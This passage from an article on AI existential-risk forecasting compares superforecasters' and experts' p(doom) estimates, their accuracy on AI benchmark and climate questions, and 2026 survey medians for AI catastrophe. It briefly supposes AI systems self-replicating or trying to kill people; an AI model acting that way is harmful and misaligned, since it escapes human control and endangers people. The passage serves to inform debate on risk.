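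Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. This helps explain why the question about self-replicating AI did comparatively well. A "yes" required a demonstration, so it would have raised the median skeptic's p(doom) from 0.1% to 1%, although that skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

This explanation has weaker evidence than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred participants' worldviews mostly from their comments and did not measure them separately. Almost any disagreement that persists after discussion can look like a difference in worldview, even if stubbornness or group loyalty caused it. A better test would be to ask people about slow and sudden change in subjects unrelated to AI, then check whether their answers predicted their p(doom).

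### Whether accuracy shows whom to believe

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. If superforecasters had been more accurate than the experts, their low estimates might have deserved more trust.

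Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
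| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters had expected AI to win a mathematical Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late, which weakens the argument that AI will follow the usual slow pace of change. Skeptics had relied on that argument to support a late date for AI displacing humans. The errors don't refute the skeptics' other arguments, since someone can underestimate AI's ability at mathematics and still be right that AI won't try to kill everyone. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises, they already thought powerful AI was more likely than he did.

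Expecting rapid technological change made the experts' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more.

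The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were included, a true correlation of zero would usually produce a result between about −0.15 and +0.15, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. A relationship would also be harder to detect because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill and most participants were already good forecasters.

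Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's p(doom). Members of the public gave much lower estimates when they were shown examples of rare events, so even people who predict ordinary events well might be poor at expressing tiny probabilities.

Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. A forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance gave survival 99.62%, and one who gave extinction 3% gave survival 97%. If humanity survived, that would favor the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

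Combining the groups' forecasts is a sensible response to this uncertainty, and the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of typical individuals. But when estimates are far apart, the result depends on how they are combined. The simple average of the project's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Averaging their odds geometrically, as the institute did for the crux, gives 1.7%, so choosing between the methods reintroduces much of the original disagreement.

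### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, LEAP, gave newer estimates in a survey between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so they aren't mainly people who study AI risk. They estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, again meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute reports these medians for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030.

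| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The 10% is therefore conditional on very fast progress, and it isn't a p(doom) because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% to a similar catastrophe without assuming rapid progress, but they were a different panel, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

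Combining these figures into an unconditional forecast requires a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one between them. LEAP's earlier question about the scenarios doesn't provide those probabilities, because it was about what share of panelists would later choose each one.

Experts who expected rapid progress to bring more danger usually said it would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt, and even optimists agreed. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

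Superforecasters rated smaller disasters as more likely than experts did. They gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Someone can expect AI to cause serious accidents and still have a very low p(doom) if they think people will respond before the damage becomes permanent.

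The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Government action before a release would be better evidence for the skeptics' belief that society can respond in time, though it wouldn't show that the response was strong enough.
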